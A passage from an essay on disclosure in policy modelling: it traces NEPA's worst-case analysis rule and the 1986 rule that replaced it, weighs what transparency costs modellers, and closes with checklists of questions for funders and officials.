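American law once required federal agencies to disclose what they didn't know. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that could significantly affect the environment, such as approving a port. Under 1978 regulations, an agency that could not get important information had to analyse the worst case and say how probable it was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a proposed oil port at Galveston, Texas, and told the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its whole cargo in the bay.

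Agencies objected that someone could always imagine a worse case. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body in charge of the regulations, replaced the duty with a new one. An agency that lacked information about significant harm now had to:

1. say so;
2. get the information, if it was essential to a reasoned choice between the options and the cost was not exorbitant;
3. otherwise explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible evidence, and evaluate the harm by methods that scientists generally accept.

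Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on pure conjecture. In 1989, the Supreme Court accepted the change.

The new rule was better for decisions because a worst case without a good estimate of its probability gives an official the same problem as the Bank of England's Scenario C. The second step is also a rough test of the value of information. However, an agency may dismiss an inconvenient hazard as conjecture, as American agencies could have done with nuclear winter before anyone had done the smoke calculations.

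The rule is no longer in force. The January 2025 executive order that withdrew the official social cost of carbon also directed the Council to propose rescinding its regulations, which ceased to apply that April. The Act still requires agencies to discuss reasonably foreseeable effects and use reliable data, but each agency now follows its own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail an impact statement needs. Funders can still write the 1986 rule into a grant agreement in one paragraph.

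### What disclosure costs

Disclosure takes time, and in March 2020 infections were doubling every few days. Spending a week documenting old code would have delayed advice by a week. Modellers in an emergency can publish in stages. They can state the model's purpose, guesses and omissions with the first result, because they already know them, then release untidy code within days and a full sensitivity analysis within months. The AQuA Book also makes an exception for urgent work, but analysts who run out of time for checks should say so in a statement that lists the known limitations.

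Modellers can publish much less when a decision is small or easy. If the seal cost only $2 million, the city would gain little from a full history of the engineers' spreadsheet.

Openness can also have drawbacks for the people who practise it. Open Philanthropy says that public writing takes effort to get right, and that it risks damaging its own reputation and upsetting the organisations it writes about. Whether openness is still worthwhile depends on who has to rely on the reasoning. Open Philanthropy still considers near-complete disclosure right for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that exists to advise the public. Modellers whose projections justify closing schools are in much the same position, because the public has to rely on their reasoning too.

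Some details are dangerous or confidential. The maps of flammable material that nuclear winter researchers want could conceivably help someone choose targets, and a company may have supplied data on condition that nobody publishes it. Here the funder can give an independent reviewer full access and publish the reviewer's report, with a note of what the modellers withheld and why. British government departments may also keep a model off the public list if people might change their behaviour when they learn about it. This exemption makes sense for a model that detects tax fraud, but departments could use it to hide almost any epidemic model, since changing the public's behaviour is often the reason for publishing one.

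The hardest objection is that opponents will exploit any doubt that modellers admit, as Clark's memorandum did with climate damage. Keeping quiet is also risky, because critics may find the doubts anyway, as titotal did when he read AI 2027's code, and then accuse the modellers of hiding them. Modellers can protect themselves better by saying which decisions a doubt affects. For example, "We don't know the damage to within a factor of ten" invites delay, so they could add "but the seal is worth $2 million anywhere in the top 85% of our range." A determined opponent will still quote only the first half, but the full sentence is much harder to misuse.

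### What a funder should ask

Before paying for a model:

- Who will use the result, for which decision, and by what date?
- What result would change that decision? If nobody can name one, the money may do more good elsewhere, unless the aim is to look for unknown hazards.
- Which inputs will you have to guess, and could we pay someone to measure one of them instead?
- How did your earlier projections turn out, and may we see the versions you replaced?
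- Who else pays you, and can they delay or prevent publication?
- What will you publish on the first day, what will follow, and what will you withhold? The answer should go into the contract, along with money for a reviewer whom the modellers didn't choose.

Before acting on one:

- What does the projection assume that we and other people will do?
- At what value would we choose differently, and how likely is the truth to be on each side of it?
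- Which three inputs matter most, where did each come from, and does the advice survive if each is as unfavourable as it could plausibly be?
- What does the model leave out, and would including it strengthen or weaken the advice?
- Has an outsider rerun the code, and has anyone compared the results with events?
- How much did the answer move in the last revision, and why?
- What would make you withdraw this advice, when might we find out, and what will it cost us to wait until then?
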